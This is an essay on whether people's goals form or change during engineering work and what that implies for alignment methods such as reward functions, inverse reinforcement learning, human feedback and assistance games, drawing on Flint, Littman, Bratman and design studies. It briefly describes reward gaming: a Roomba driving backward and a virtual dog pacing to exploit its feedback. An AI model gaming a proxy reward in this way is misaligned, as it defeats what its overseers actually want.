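# Do human intentions change during engineering work, and what does that mean for giving goals to AI systems?

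## How people tell machines what they want, and the assumption of a fixed intention

People tell a machine what they want by writing a program, stating an objective, showing examples, or approving or disapproving of what it does. Whatever they give the machine in this way is a specification. Much research in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, concerns specifications that go wrong. Most of that research assumes that a person already has a goal, meaning an outcome they are trying to bring about, and an intention, meaning a commitment that settles what they will do and guides their further planning.

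Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher and former robotics engineer, questioned the assumption that people have a fixed intention and only need to communicate it. He did so in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, the day after a seminar talk by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, on the ways people have found to convey their intentions to machines. Flint thought all of these methods relied on that assumption. In his own engineering work, he and his colleagues kept revising what they were trying to do, not just how they described it, as each prototype revealed something they had not foreseen. If engineers in general work like this, there may be no complete goal for a machine to extract at the start of a project.

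### Littman's four routes

The oldest way to tell a machine what to do is direct programming, in which a person writes rules and the machine follows them. Most people find this hard. Littman described studies in which non-programmers built simple if-then rules about a dog and the weather, and most of them had trouble telling "if the dog goes outside while it is raining" from "if it starts raining while the dog is outside". A rule triggered by the dog going outside won't run if the dog is already outside when the rain starts. Flint was not sure that this difficulty is the main reason to look for alternatives to programming, but he agreed that people need ways to instruct machines at least partly by example.

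A person can also specify a goal and let the machine work out how to achieve it. In reinforcement learning, the person writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to states or actions, and the machine searches for the behaviour that collects the highest total. That number is nearly always a proxy for what the person wants. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba began driving backward, which scored well under those rules. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law. When someone optimizes hard for a proxy, it stops being a reliable measure of what they cared about.

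If a reward function is hard to write, the machine may be able to work it out. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task, and the machine searches for a reward function that would explain each of the person's actions as an attempt to maximize it. Christian's *What Humans Want* describes the method as inferring the rewards that "people appear to be pursuing".

Unfortunately, any demonstration fits far too many reward functions. Suppose a woman walks to work along the river every morning. She may like the river, or dislike the traffic, or want to pass the bakery. A function that gives one point for exactly the steps she took fits just as well as any of these, and so does a function that gives zero to everything, since under that function no route is worse than another. The machine therefore needs a prior, a weighting of the candidate reward functions that it holds before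 it sees any behaviour, and somebody has to write the prior. As Flint remarks, this turns the problem of writing a good reward function into the problem of writing a good prior. (The search is also computationally intractable in full generality.)

The remaining method uses neither the written function nor the prior. Instead, a person watches the machine learn and gives every reward. Evans (2017) lists similar options for reinforcement learners: hand-code the reward function, learn from demonstrations, or have a human provide rewards online. Having a person give the rewards is slow, and it can go wrong even though the person can see what the machine just did and say whether it was good. Littman's example of such a failure was a virtual dog.

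### The dog that never reaches the door

The task is to teach the dog to walk to a door without stepping on the flowers. Flint does not name the study, but his account matches experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), by Ho, Cushman, Littman and colleagues. The yard in those experiments is a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the door is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog can follow the path to the door in four steps (up, up, right, right).

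Suppose the teacher gives 1 point for every step onto the path, takes away 5 for every step onto flowers, and gives 5 for reaching the door, which ends the session. A dog that walks straight home collects 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 8 points. A dog that takes one step back and one step forward before going in collects 10. Each further pair of steps adds 2 more, so with no time limit, the way to get the most points is to pace up and down the path forever.

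Discounting future rewards does not necessarily help. Reinforcement learners usually do this by multiplying a reward *n* steps away by γⁿ, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, endless pacing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, while the straight walk is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 5 × 0.729, or about 6.4. Going in is worth more than pacing only if the prize at the door exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points here and 100 points with weaker discounting at γ = 0.99.

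The fix Flint reports is a small penalty for each step on the path. Suppose the dog loses 1 point for each step on the path and 10 for each step on flowers, and earns 10 for reaching the door. The dog now goes home, because the straight walk earns the most, 10 − 3 = 7. Turning back and forth once lowers this to 5, and cutting across the middle of the garden, over a single tile of flowers, earns −2.

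Punishing every correct step except the last is an odd way to train a dog, and people don't do it. Ho and colleagues showed 39 participants each possible move in the yard and let them respond on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Of the 39, 36 produced at least one loop that a reward-maximizing learner could exploit. Flint's statement that most participants rewarded the dog for walking on the path simplifies the data slightly. A group of 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the door, which produces the pacing in the sums above. Another 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Their feedback could also be exploited. The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, go down twice through the flowers, and step left out of the garden to where it started, for four rewards and two punishments. On a scale from −1 to +1 per step, the average participant's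 feedback for this loop added up to +1.20.

Teaching one dog over a longer period helps somewhat. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The experimenters had scripted the dog's moves, and on the last day it walked that same loop. The average net reward for the loop had fallen to +0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave the dog a net reward for it.

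The researchers' explanation is that people mean their rewards as messages. A teacher gives a dog a treat to say "that step was right", and does not expect the dog to hoard treats. A learner that interprets feedback this way can pick up the correct route despite the loops. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports that feedback also depends on how the learner behaved before. People training a virtual dog tended to praise an action if the dog had previously behaved badly and to punish the same action if it had behaved well.

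People can also specify goals without numerical rewards. Flint complains that none of the reward-based methods has a natural place for a plain rule such as "stop at red lights", which a driving instructor would just state. Littman (2022), in *Programming Agents via Evaluative Feedback*, likewise argues that rewards can make behaviours difficult to express, and turns to linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, never or eventually. In that language, the dog's task can be stated briefly as "never be in the flowers, and eventually be at the door".

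The teachers in the experiment had no doubt about the goal, though, because the experimenters had told them what the dog should do. Even among the 16 who rewarded nearly any step on the path, 11 had mentioned going to the house when asked beforehand to say in their own words what the dog was to learn. The teachers' only difficulty was communicating the goal. The Roomba's owner also knew that he wanted his furniture left alone. Failures like these are good reasons to improve how people communicate goals to machines, but they can't settle Flint's question, because they can't show that people always have a definite goal to communicate.

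### Assistance games and value learning

In a newer proposal, the assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. The machine has to serve that function while learning what it is. For example, a household robot laying the table may not know whether its owner wants the good glasses. It can watch which ones she takes out, or hold one up and wait for a nod. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting. Dylan Hadfield-Menell discussed the founding papers on the podcast AXRP (2021). He wrote them with Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and, for one of them, Smitha Milli.

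The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which had organized Littman's seminar, has built much of its research around this idea. In the model that CHAI (2022) proposes, the machine's objective is to help people realize the future they prefer, the machine is explicitly uncertain about their preferences, and human behaviour provides evidence of them. CHAI contrasts this with the "standard model" of AI, in which designers build a machine to achieve a fixed, known objective. CHAI's model drops the assumption that the objective is known, but the basic version of the assistance game still treats it as fixed. The machine updates its estimate of the reward function as evidence comes in, while the function itself stays the same. The model therefore doesn't answer Flint, who wrote that assistance games rest on a fixed intention so far as he could tell.

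Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games are both forms of value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback so that an AI system can act on it. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, warns that "what people want" covers several things, because people have various kinds of desires and preferences, and perhaps reward functions too. Each method also relies on an assumption about the person who uses it.

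| Route | What the person supplies | What the designer takes as given about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct programming | Rules | Can state the desired behaviour in advance |
| Written reward function | A number for each state or action | Can say in advance how good each outcome would be |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Acts, more or less competently, in pursuit of one reward function |
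| Rewards by hand | Approval or disapproval, case by case | Judges by the same standard from beginning to end |
| Assistance game | Any behaviour that carries evidence | Knows the shared reward function, which does not change during the game |

A seminar participant suggested picturing a space of all possible machine behaviours. Rules exclude parts of the space, a reward function assigns every point a value, demonstrations mark a few good points, and rewards given by hand score the points the machine happens to visit. The picture is helpful and makes Flint's worry easy to see, because in each case the desired behaviour is already somewhere in the space for the machine to find.

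The methods behind today's chatbots still assume that people already have an intention to be inferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model toward the ones people prefer. Stanford RL Forum's talk *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference* explains that the algorithms assume a mapping from a person's desires to the labels that person gives, then invert it to infer "the hidden desires of humans". The talk also covers how designers can help people conform more closely to the chosen mapping. Research on interfaces starts from a similar assumption. Terry's *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI* sets "specification alignment" as one aim, meaning that users can reliably communicate objectives to an AI and check that it has interpreted them correctly. Users can't make that check while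 they are still working out the objective.

### Fixed goals, formed goals and three questions

On the *fixed-goal view*, one of two competing views of the person, a stable goal underlies a person's changing requests, and a machine can in principle receive or infer it. People need not be able to articulate this goal or even be conscious of it. They may misjudge how to achieve it, forget a constraint, or ask for the wrong thing and say so when they see the result. The view helps explain the complaint "that's not what I meant", and it implies that a machine's interpretation of what someone wants can be right or wrong.

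On the *formed-goal view*, at least some goals form or change during the work, so there is no complete goal to convey at the start. People may still begin with some goals. An engineer, for example, may have firm opinions about cost and safety but none about a trade-off she has never faced.

Suppose, again, that the dog's owner asks for a dog that stays off the flowers. A month later she finds that she enjoys watching him roll about in the garden, so she digs up two of the beds and asks for a dog that fetches. A defender of fixed goals would say that she wanted a pleasant garden all along and has learned what makes one pleasant. An opponent would say that, until she had lived with the dog, there was no fact about how many flowers she would give up for him. It is hard to tell from her actions who is right, because a sufficiently general goal will fit almost any sequence of changes. Demonstrations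 fail to determine a reward function for the same reason.

Flint's post touches on three separate questions: whether people's intentions change during a piece of work, whether some deeper goal stays constant while those intentions change, and what a machine should do in either case.

Quanta Magazine lists changes in people's values over a lifetime among the familiar obstacles to teaching human values to machines. Flint's claim is about a much shorter span, the months or years of a single project, and about intentions that an engineer might soon give to an AI assistant. Someone could accept this claim and still believe that a deeper goal stays constant. Flint considers the objection that "make money" or "grow the company" stayed fixed above everything else, and rejects it because that was not his experience. He concedes that one could describe his projects as a long struggle to communicate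 one fixed intention, but thinks it "a stretch". His evidence is one engineer's testimony about his own mind, which won't be enough for anyone who thinks people can be wrong about their own goals.

Neither view settles what to build. Even if goals are fixed, a machine should not lock in a person's first request, because first requests are poor evidence of what people want. If people form their goals as they go, a designer might have the machine follow the latest instruction, help the person think, or hold off on anything hard to undo. Flint wants person and machine to align themselves with something bigger than either. A commenter on his post agreed that the examples show an AI system should be aware that human intentions can change, but did not see why it followed that there is anything bigger to align with. The examples alone do not show that there is.

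## What counts as an intention changing

Most changes engineers make don't alter their intentions. An engineer who replaces a cracked bracket with a thicker one still intends to build the same machine. Flint's claim is about changes in what the engineer is trying to do, and the everyday word "intention" is too vague to distinguish these from other changes.

In his longest example, he imagines building a wind monitor for paragliders that stands at a flying site, measures the wind and reports it over the mobile phone network. Before he starts, he probably has several relevant *desires*. He may want to be useful, earn money and keep his evenings free, and he can go on wanting all of these even if they conflict. His *goal* might be to let paragliders check the wind before they drive to the hill. He has an *intention* once he commits to building the monitor.

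Commitment separates an intention from even a very strong desire. A person weighs a desire against other influences on their conduct, while an intention settles what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) states that intention "is not merely predominant desire". *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, relies on the same distinction.

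Some philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, doubt that an intention is a state of mind. For them, someone who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is already in the process of doing so, however little has happened yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this view with the example of a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He still intends to take the shortest route although he is no longer on it, so people's actions are an imperfect guide to their intentions.

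A *plan* arranges intentions into ends and steps, and someone must have adopted it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sets out a design for an artificial agent's reasoning that separates the plans the agent has adopted from the recipes it merely knows. Similarly, Flint might know how to turn a gadget into a company without planning to do it.

When engineers state explicitly what they are to solve, with their assumptions, constraints and criteria of success, they have a *problem formulation*. A *specification* is what they then hand to the machine. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, worked out a compact way of relating such things. As the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarizes them, a requirement expresses what the customer desires, and domain knowledge describes the world as it would be without the machine.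 A specification, in their narrower sense, is something that programmers can implement directly. Ernst, Borgida and colleagues (2014), in *An Overview of Requirements Evolution*, write the relation, slightly simplified here, as

W, S ⊢ R

If the domain knowledge W is true and the system meets the specification S, then it satisfies the requirements R. Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. If W turns out to be false, the engineers may need a new S even though they still want what they wanted before.

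Even a change in R can leave older, more basic requirements unchanged. Ernst and colleagues give the example of a soccer stadium that takes card payments and has to comply with the card industry's security standard. To comply, it adds a requirement to scramble card numbers securely, and it has to replace its payment terminals because they cannot do this. The stadium still wants to accept cards and avoid penalties, and the new requirement follows from those older requirements.

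### Partial plans and stubborn intentions

People commit to plans before working out every step. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman describes his own intention to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He hasn't decided how to get to the airport. Because he intends to fly, he has to work that out, and his other plans rule out some of the options. He is meeting an old friend in the afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine, which leaves a cab or a bus. Choosing the cab fills in the plan. Bratman thinks a rational plan can be incomplete at the start, but it must be consistent, both internally and with the planner's beliefs, and she must fill in the means by the time she needs them.

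Someone watching a person fill in the details of a plan could easily mistake this for a change of mind. In a note, Bratman treats some changes as typical of someone who is keeping her intention. If she intends to hit a target and learns that it is not where she thought, she will aim somewhere else because she still intends to hit it.

People also don't readily reconsider their intentions. If they reopened every plan whenever they learned something, planning would be of little use and others couldn't coordinate with them. Bratman distinguishes several effects of new information. If I learn that I can't do what I intend, I have to reconsider. If I learn of one more reason in its favour, I normally carry on. But suppose I chose the theatre over a piano concert, and then find at the door that the tickets cost more than I expected, or hear on the way of a string quartet playing the same evening.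 I now have some reason to reconsider, but doing so takes time and may upset other plans. Bratman calls this a "would-change" case if reconsidering would rationally lead me to drop the theatre. Even then, it can be reasonable not to reconsider, because the benefit of changing plans might not justify the time and disruption.

An engineer may carry on with a project that she would drop if she stopped to think about it, so an unchanged intention is weak evidence of an unchanged goal. People can also abandon plans without reconsidering them. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) proposes an additional norm for planners, "plasticity", mainly to cover these cases.

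A bigger problem for Flint is that a changed intention is weak evidence of a changed goal. Bratman assumes that the person's relevant intrinsic desires, the things he wants for their own sake, stay the same. Only his beliefs change, and he may still be right to give up the theatre. A defender of the fixed-goal view can therefore agree that engineers constantly drop and replace intentions, and claim only that what they ultimately want stays the same.

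### Three ways to leave a detail open

Ram and colleagues distinguish three kinds of detail that a partial plan can leave open. A detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would satisfy the person. Someone who tells an audio program to add a sound to a scene may not mind how loud it is or where it is placed. A detail is *underexpressed* if the person has a specific answer but has not conveyed it. A parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" and still be unable to spell it out for a monitoring system. A detail is *indeterminate* if the person has no answer yet but is not indifferent. If she saw some alternatives, she would accept some and reject others, and she would form the missing condition as she did so. For example, a designer may shuffle sketches around a canvas to find out what she wants.

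The wind monitor could have all three. Flint may not care what colour the casing is. He may have a particular hill in mind and not have mentioned it. He may have no idea how many missing readings a day he would accept in exchange for a cheaper device, although he would certainly mind if somebody else picked the number.

Underexpressed details are consistent with the fixed-goal view, because the person already has an answer that a good listener could find. Underconstrained details are also consistent with it, because a goal can be definite without specifying a colour. Only indeterminate details are a problem for it, because the person cares about the answer but does not have one, so nobody could have extracted a complete goal from her at the start.

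The three are hard to tell apart from outside. Three engineers may all say the mast should be two metres tall, when one has meant two metres all along, one has just decided, and one has picked a number to end the conversation. Ram and colleagues had a similar problem with their 198 papers. A system's description does not reveal what its users had in mind, so they classified each design by its assumptions about the user. Their definitions are useful here, but their counts can't show how often people actually lack an answer.

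### Five kinds of change

These distinctions let us separate five things people might mean by a change of intention. The examples in the table are about someone building a garden shed.

| Kind of change | Example | Does it contradict the fixed-goal view? |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected belief about the world | The ground is wetter than she thought, so she raises the floor | No |
| An unspoken aim made explicit | She realizes that she has been assuming the shed must not block the kitchen window | No |
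| An open detail settled | She compares two layouts and decides that she wants a workbench | Only if the detail was indeterminate |
| A trade-off reweighted | She used to put low cost above looks and now puts looks first | Only if her priorities changed, and not just her beliefs about the options |
| A goal dropped or replaced | She gives up on the shed and digs a pond | Only if no unchanged higher goal explains the switch |

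Reweighting is especially hard to detect, because a corrected belief can produce the same choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Flint gives the light frame for his monitor 7 out of 10 for sturdiness and 9 for portability, and gives the heavy frame 9 and 4. If he cares equally about both qualities, the light frame wins by 16 to 13. Then a storm flattens it, and he lowers its sturdiness score to 3. The heavy frame now wins by 13 to 12, though his priorities haven't changed. Suppose instead that there was no storm, but he came to care three times as much about sturdiness as about portability. With the original scores, the heavy frame wins by 31 to 30. He switches frames in both cases, so someone who saw only the switch could not tell whether his beliefs or his priorities had changed.

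Whether someone has dropped a goal depends on how generally we describe it. Ernst and colleagues wonder whether software has any enduring requirements, and suspect that those that endure do so because they are abstract. A requirement that a payment system connect to the customer's bank will outlast almost any change, but a requirement that it connect using SSL, a particular security protocol, may not last once someone breaks the protocol. Similarly, if a shed-builder just wants a nicer garden, she still has that goal after she digs a pond instead. To test the fixed-goal view fairly, we have to describe the goal specifically enough that some possible change would count against the view.

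Requirements engineers classify changes by origin, which doesn't settle whether an intention has changed. For example, the University of St Andrews' *Enduring and volatile requirements* has a class of "emergent" requirements, which emerge as the customer's understanding of the system develops. This class covers both a customer who has found words for an old wish and one who has a new wish.

### Flint's own projects

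In his first job after graduate school, Flint worked on visual-inertial navigation, which tracks a device's movement using a camera and motion sensors. His team's problem formulation assumed that the camera captured every pixel of a video frame at the same instant. Phone cameras have rolling shutters, which capture each row of pixels slightly after the previous one. The delay mattered, so the team had to change the formulation. In the notation above, W was false. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone ever wanted something other than accurate tracking. This is a corrected belief, and Flint says he has more in mind than flaws in explicit assumptions.

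Flint later founded a company with two others to build autonomous food-delivery robots. At first the founders weren't clear that they had started it partly because they loved robotics. Once they were, they changed some of their pitching and hiring. Flint describes this as discovering an assumption they hadn't known they were making, so it looks like an unspoken aim made explicit. By his account, the love of robotics was there from the start, and a patient questioner might have drawn it out.

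A proponent of formed goals could still object that many motives lead people to start companies without becoming aims of the company. The founders' love of robotics was a desire, and at first it only influenced what they did. It became one of their commitments when they began to pitch and hire with it in mind. If that is right, their intentions changed while their desires stayed the same, and the case is still consistent with the fixed-goal view as long as the goal that view calls fixed is a desire.

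Flint's strongest claim is about his work on autonomous cars at a large corporation, where he says the team continuously refined its intentions, not only how it formulated them. This is testimony from someone in a position to know that such change happens. But he gives no example, so we can't tell whether the team settled open details, came to value a smooth ride more and a quick one less, or replaced one goal with another. Each of these would bear differently on the fixed-goal view.

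### The wind monitor, step by step

Flint describes the wind monitor in more detail, but the example is hypothetical, so there are no notebooks to check for what he wanted in the first week.

He begins by putting a few prototypes at paragliding sites, where high winds easily knock them over, so he builds a more robust frame. The fixed-goal reading probably explains this better, because he surely wanted the monitors to stay upright from the beginning and had misjudged the wind or the frame. The formed-goal view is plausible only for the smaller question of how much wind the frame has to survive. Hardly anyone paraglides in a gale, so a monitor that fell over in one might have been good enough if it was easy to put back up. He may have had no opinion about that until a prototype broke.

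Next he discovers that the phone network has longer outages than he expected, and he changes the code to wait for them to pass. On the fixed-goal view, he is like the person who learns that the target is somewhere else. He wants to deliver readings, he had a false belief about the network, and he adjusts. But while the code waits, paragliders see an old reading or none. He could have paid for a satellite link or given up on the sites with bad coverage. By choosing to wait, he decides how stale a reading he will tolerate, and he quite likely hadn't decided that before the outages made him choose. So the best interpretation under the formed-goal view is that he corrected a belief and settled an indeterminate detail of his goal in the same code change.

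Flint then learns that paragliding hobbyists want to know how variable the wind speed is, as well as its current value, and he changes the display to show them. The hobbyists may always have cared about gusts and never been asked, or they may have noticed what was missing only once they had a display to look at. On the fixed-goal reading, Flint's own goal was to tell paragliders what they need to know about the wind, and he was mistaken about what that was. This is a good reading, since he makes the change without any sign of reluctance.

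On the formed-goal reading, he had set out to report wind speed, and we supply the goal of reporting "what paragliders need to know" afterwards because we know how the story went. He could have told the hobbyists that variability belonged in a different device. Their request made him decide how much the device should follow its users' wishes and how much his own idea of it, which he may never have considered before. I don't think the story contains enough detail to choose between these readings.

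Finally, he discovers that he does not really want to build a company around the product and just wants a hobby project. He scales down his vision and stops pitching to funders. This step supports the formed-goal view best. Pitching to funders goes beyond wishing, so he had intended to build a company, and he gave up that intention.

Bratman and colleagues distinguish two ways of abandoning a plan. If the plan was a means to an end that the person still intends, her larger plan is now incomplete, and she will normally look for another means. If she adopted it only to satisfy some desire, she may do nothing further unless an opportunity comes along. Flint does not look for another way to start a company or make money, and so seems to have abandoned the end as well as the means.

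A defender of the fixed-goal view could reply that Flint's underlying desires never changed, and his wording supports this. He says that he *discovers* he does not *really* want a company, which is how people talk about something that was already true. Perhaps he wanted absorbing work on a useful object, thought a company was the way to get it, and found out otherwise. He also says that each prototype gave him new information, which updated his intentions "at the deepest level". But in Bratman's example, new information changes the theatre-goer's intention while his desires stay the same. Flint's story would refute the fixed-goal view only if the information changed what he wanted for its own sake, and the story leaves open whether it did.

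### Asking the earlier self

One test is to ask what the earlier person would have done with the later person's knowledge. If Flint had known on the first day everything he would later learn about frames, networks, hobbyists and funders, would he have chosen the aim he ended up with? And was there already, on that first day, a fact about what he would have chosen? This test resembles Bratman's would-change cases, except that Bratman asks what a person would do if he reconsidered now, whereas here the person has the later knowledge from the beginning.

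If the informed beginner would have chosen the later aim, information alone explains the change and the fixed-goal view still holds. If he would have chosen something else, information can't explain the change. He may have been tired, made a mistake, or come to care about different things. If there was no fact about what he would have chosen, that part of his goal did not exist yet.

The easy cases come out as expected. Flint's navigation team would have allowed for rolling shutters if they had known about them on the first day. Flint would have built the stronger frame if he had known about the wind. The robotics founders would presumably have agreed if someone had told them that they loved robotics, but this is less certain because they only had to learn something about themselves.

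The test doesn't work for the company. Hearing about an experience is different from having it, so a beginner who is told he won't enjoy running a company may accept this and start pitching anyway. If we imagine giving him the experience itself, he goes through the process that may have formed the new aim, and his choice no longer shows what he wanted before it. Telling him that he will end up preferring a hobby doesn't help either, because it tells him the outcome without giving him any reason to share that preference.

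The order in which someone learns the facts may also matter. Ram and colleagues make a related point about systems that offer users a set of options: "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent." Suppose Flint would have chosen the company if he had heard about the eager hobbyists first, and the hobby if he had heard about the funders first. Then there is no single aim that the informed beginner would have chosen, which would be good evidence that the goal formed along the way. But Flint can't repeat his first day in a different order to find out. In practice, people answer the test from memory, after they have settled on the later aim and got used to it. A note written on the first day, saying what would make him give up the company, would be better evidence than his recollection.

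Even a clean result would not settle one disagreement. Suppose Flint would have chosen the hobby no matter how someone presented the facts or in what order. A defender of fixed goals would say he wanted this all along. Her opponent would answer that being ready to form a goal under certain conditions is not the same as having it, just as dry wood that would burn if lit is not yet on fire. They agree about everything Flint would do on the first day, but disagree about whether that is enough for him to have had the goal.

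## How engineers revise a problem while solving it

Design researchers ask people to think aloud while they work, to avoid relying on their memories of a project. They record the session and analyse the transcript, or protocol, which shows what a designer said she was trying to do at a given point, before she knew how the work would turn out. Larger engineering projects leave dated specifications, contracts and test reports that serve a similar purpose.

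These records contain many revised problem formulations. To tell whether any of these revisions changed the engineer's goal, we have to look at what prompted each one and what the engineer did next.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) analysed the work of nine industrial designers with five to twenty years of experience. Each had two and a half hours to produce a concept for a "litter disposal system" on a new Dutch train. An experimenter had information sheets on single topics, such as an interview with the client or a survey of passengers, and handed one over whenever the designer asked about its topic. Five design teachers later graded the nine concepts.

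All nine designers interpreted the brief differently. Some started by deciding whether they were designing something new or redesigning the existing bin. Others first decided whether to prioritize the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners. They kept adjusting the assignment as they worked, partly to fit the time they had.

In the 26th minute, the third designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train. He asked whether this was outside the assignment, and said he liked to manipulate assignments because they were often too narrow. Then he realized that trains already had a waste system, the toilets, and asked how they worked. He was shocked to learn that they were holes in the floor that opened onto the track, and made changing them a new goal. He started designing a container that would suck in all the litter and compress it, and asked to talk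 to the railway company about how he was interpreting the assignment.

This looks more like a goal that formed during the work than anything else Dorst and Cross report. The designer had just proposed a hole that would drop litter on the track, yet he objected when he found that the toilets emptied there too. But he may have wanted clean tracks all along and not thought about where the litter would land. Or he may have minded sewage more than litter, in which case his opinions were consistent throughout. The protocol shows that he formed the intention to redesign the toilets partway through the session, but it can't show whether the standard he judged them by was also new.

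The fourth designer's revisions are easier to classify. In the 20th minute, he noticed that the brief said "litter system", so his assignment grew to include how the litter left the train. Later he narrowed it again by keeping the railway's existing emptying method, then dropped the idea of building the bin into a seat "because of time pressure". These are changes of plan. He had read the brief more closely and then cut what he couldn't finish, and with another week he might well have gone back to the seat idea.

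All nine designers also made one revision in common. They put together four facts scattered across the information sheets: newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, passengers left them on the luggage racks, the cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway wanted a greener image and was thinking about recycling. The designers then decided to collect newspapers separately. They felt they had found the real problem behind the assignment, and each of them thought the idea was original. In an earlier study, all 21 students who worked on the same assignment had come up with the same idea.

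This agreement supports the fixed-goal view, at least for the newspapers. If a change of aim comes from information alone, people who start with the same brief and learn the same facts should end up with the same new aim, and all 30 did. The order of the facts does not seem to have mattered much, since the nine professionals asked for the sheets themselves and probably saw them in different orders. After correcting their belief about what train litter consists of, the designers disagreed about what to build. Some added a newspaper rack to the bin, while others planned for a compartment, a carriage or the whole train. The facts did not settle that choice, so the designers' own preferences could affect it more.

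The teachers gave their highest overall marks to the fourth designer (7.0 out of 10) and the third (6.6). The other seven concepts scored between 3.4 and 5.6. All nine designers reinterpreted the brief, so there is no comparison group to show whether the top two scored higher because they handled it freely.

Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, went back to the same nine protocols and sorted the designers' statements into eight activities. On average, 26.9% of the statements generated partial solutions, and only 3.6% defined the problem. Kruger and Cross classified none of the third designer's statements as defining the problem, even though he had extended his assignment to the toilets. His revision came from a proposed solution, the hole in the floor. They call this way of working "solution driven", meaning that a designer spends little time on the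 problem at first and may reframe it later to suit a promising solution. Someone who looked for changed aims only in a separate problem-definition stage would therefore have missed the biggest change in the study.

Kruger and Cross also report that the solution-driven designers tended to score higher for creativity and lower for overall quality. The solution-driven designers averaged 5.9 for creativity and 4.6 overall, compared with 5.1 and 5.2 for the problem-driven designers. Each group had only three people, so one different designer could have reversed either result.

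### Problem and solution changing together

Dorst and Cross call what the designers they studied did *co-evolution*, meaning that the understanding of a problem and its proposed solutions change each other. A designer finds some structure in the problem, such as a cluster of facts about newspapers, and uses it to sketch part of a solution. The sketch changes how she sees the problem, and she checks whether her new view of it still fits her earlier ideas. She continues until the problem and solution match.

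The co-evolution model comes from computing. Maher and Poon (1995), in *Co-evolution of the fitness function and design solution for design exploration*, started from genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, score each with a fitness function, and breed new candidates from the best. Programmers usually define the fitness function in advance. Maher and Poon objected that practical design rarely works this way, especially in its early stages, so they let the fitness function change along with the designs.

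Maher and Tang describe a later version in *Co-evolution as a computational and cognitive model of design*. Their program keeps a population of possible requirements and a population of possible solutions. It derives a fitness function from the requirements and breeds solutions until they become similar to each other. Then it derives a new fitness function from the solutions and breeds requirements until they converge too. It uses the new requirements to search for solutions again, and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition.

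The objective changes only between searches, never within one. The programmer also has to write the rule that turns a set of solutions into a score for requirements, and that rule stays the same throughout. The rule describes only how to revise the outcomes the designer is trying to bring about, so it would be a strange sort of goal, although someone who believes in fixed goals could point to it as the stable one.

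*Abstracting and formalising the design co-evolution model* (Gero, Kannengiesser and Crilly, 2022) illustrates human co-evolution with a race-car designer who wants to raise a car's average speed around a track. The designer narrows this to the problem of accelerating faster, which suggests a more powerful engine. Then the designer thinks of better brakes. These would not improve acceleration, but they would let the car brake later before each corner, and the designer adopts later braking as the new problem.

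The brakes solve a problem the designer had not yet posed, which is the pattern that interests co-evolution researchers. But the designer wants a faster lap throughout the design process, and acceleration and late braking are both ways to get one, so even this textbook example is consistent with a fixed goal.

Researchers also use "co-evolution" to mean different things. According to Gero and colleagues, some mean that a designer's attention alternates between the problem and the solution, and others mean that the problem and the solution actually change. Gero and colleagues use the second meaning and require that the problem and the solution influence each other.

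Maher and Tang studied a design student who had 40 minutes to design an electric kettle that would help prevent scalds. They distinguished four things he did with the requirements: adding one, refining one, searching for new ones without immediate success, and re-examining those he already had. Only the first two change the problem. When he noticed that a tall, thin kettle could tip over, he added a wide base to his requirements. When he reread the brief to check what it asked for, he turned his attention to the problem without changing it.

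Even the requirements he added were mostly modest, and he could have come up with all of them without coming to want anything new. The wide base follows from the concern about scalds in the brief and a fact about tall kettles, much as the soccer stadium's encryption requirement followed from wanting to take card payments. He added a logo because customers had to recognize the product. He considered a temperature meter late in the session, but it had already come up near the start.

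*Method in their madness* (Cash, Gonçalves and Dorst, 2023) makes the broader criticism that the model describes designers going back and forth between problem and solution but does not explain how this happens or when it should. The paper proposes that a designer's sense of uncertainty drives the process, and reports that transcripts from an earlier study of idea generation support this.

They also observe that the same thought can be a solution at one moment and a problem at the next. In their example, a fictional designer is trying to help young children sleep. She thinks of helping them feel less afraid of the dark, which is a possible solution. When she then asks how to do that, it becomes a problem. The number of problem changes in a protocol therefore depends partly on where the researcher draws the line between problem and solution, so it would be a poor measure of how often people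 change their goals.

### Clients, teams and longer projects

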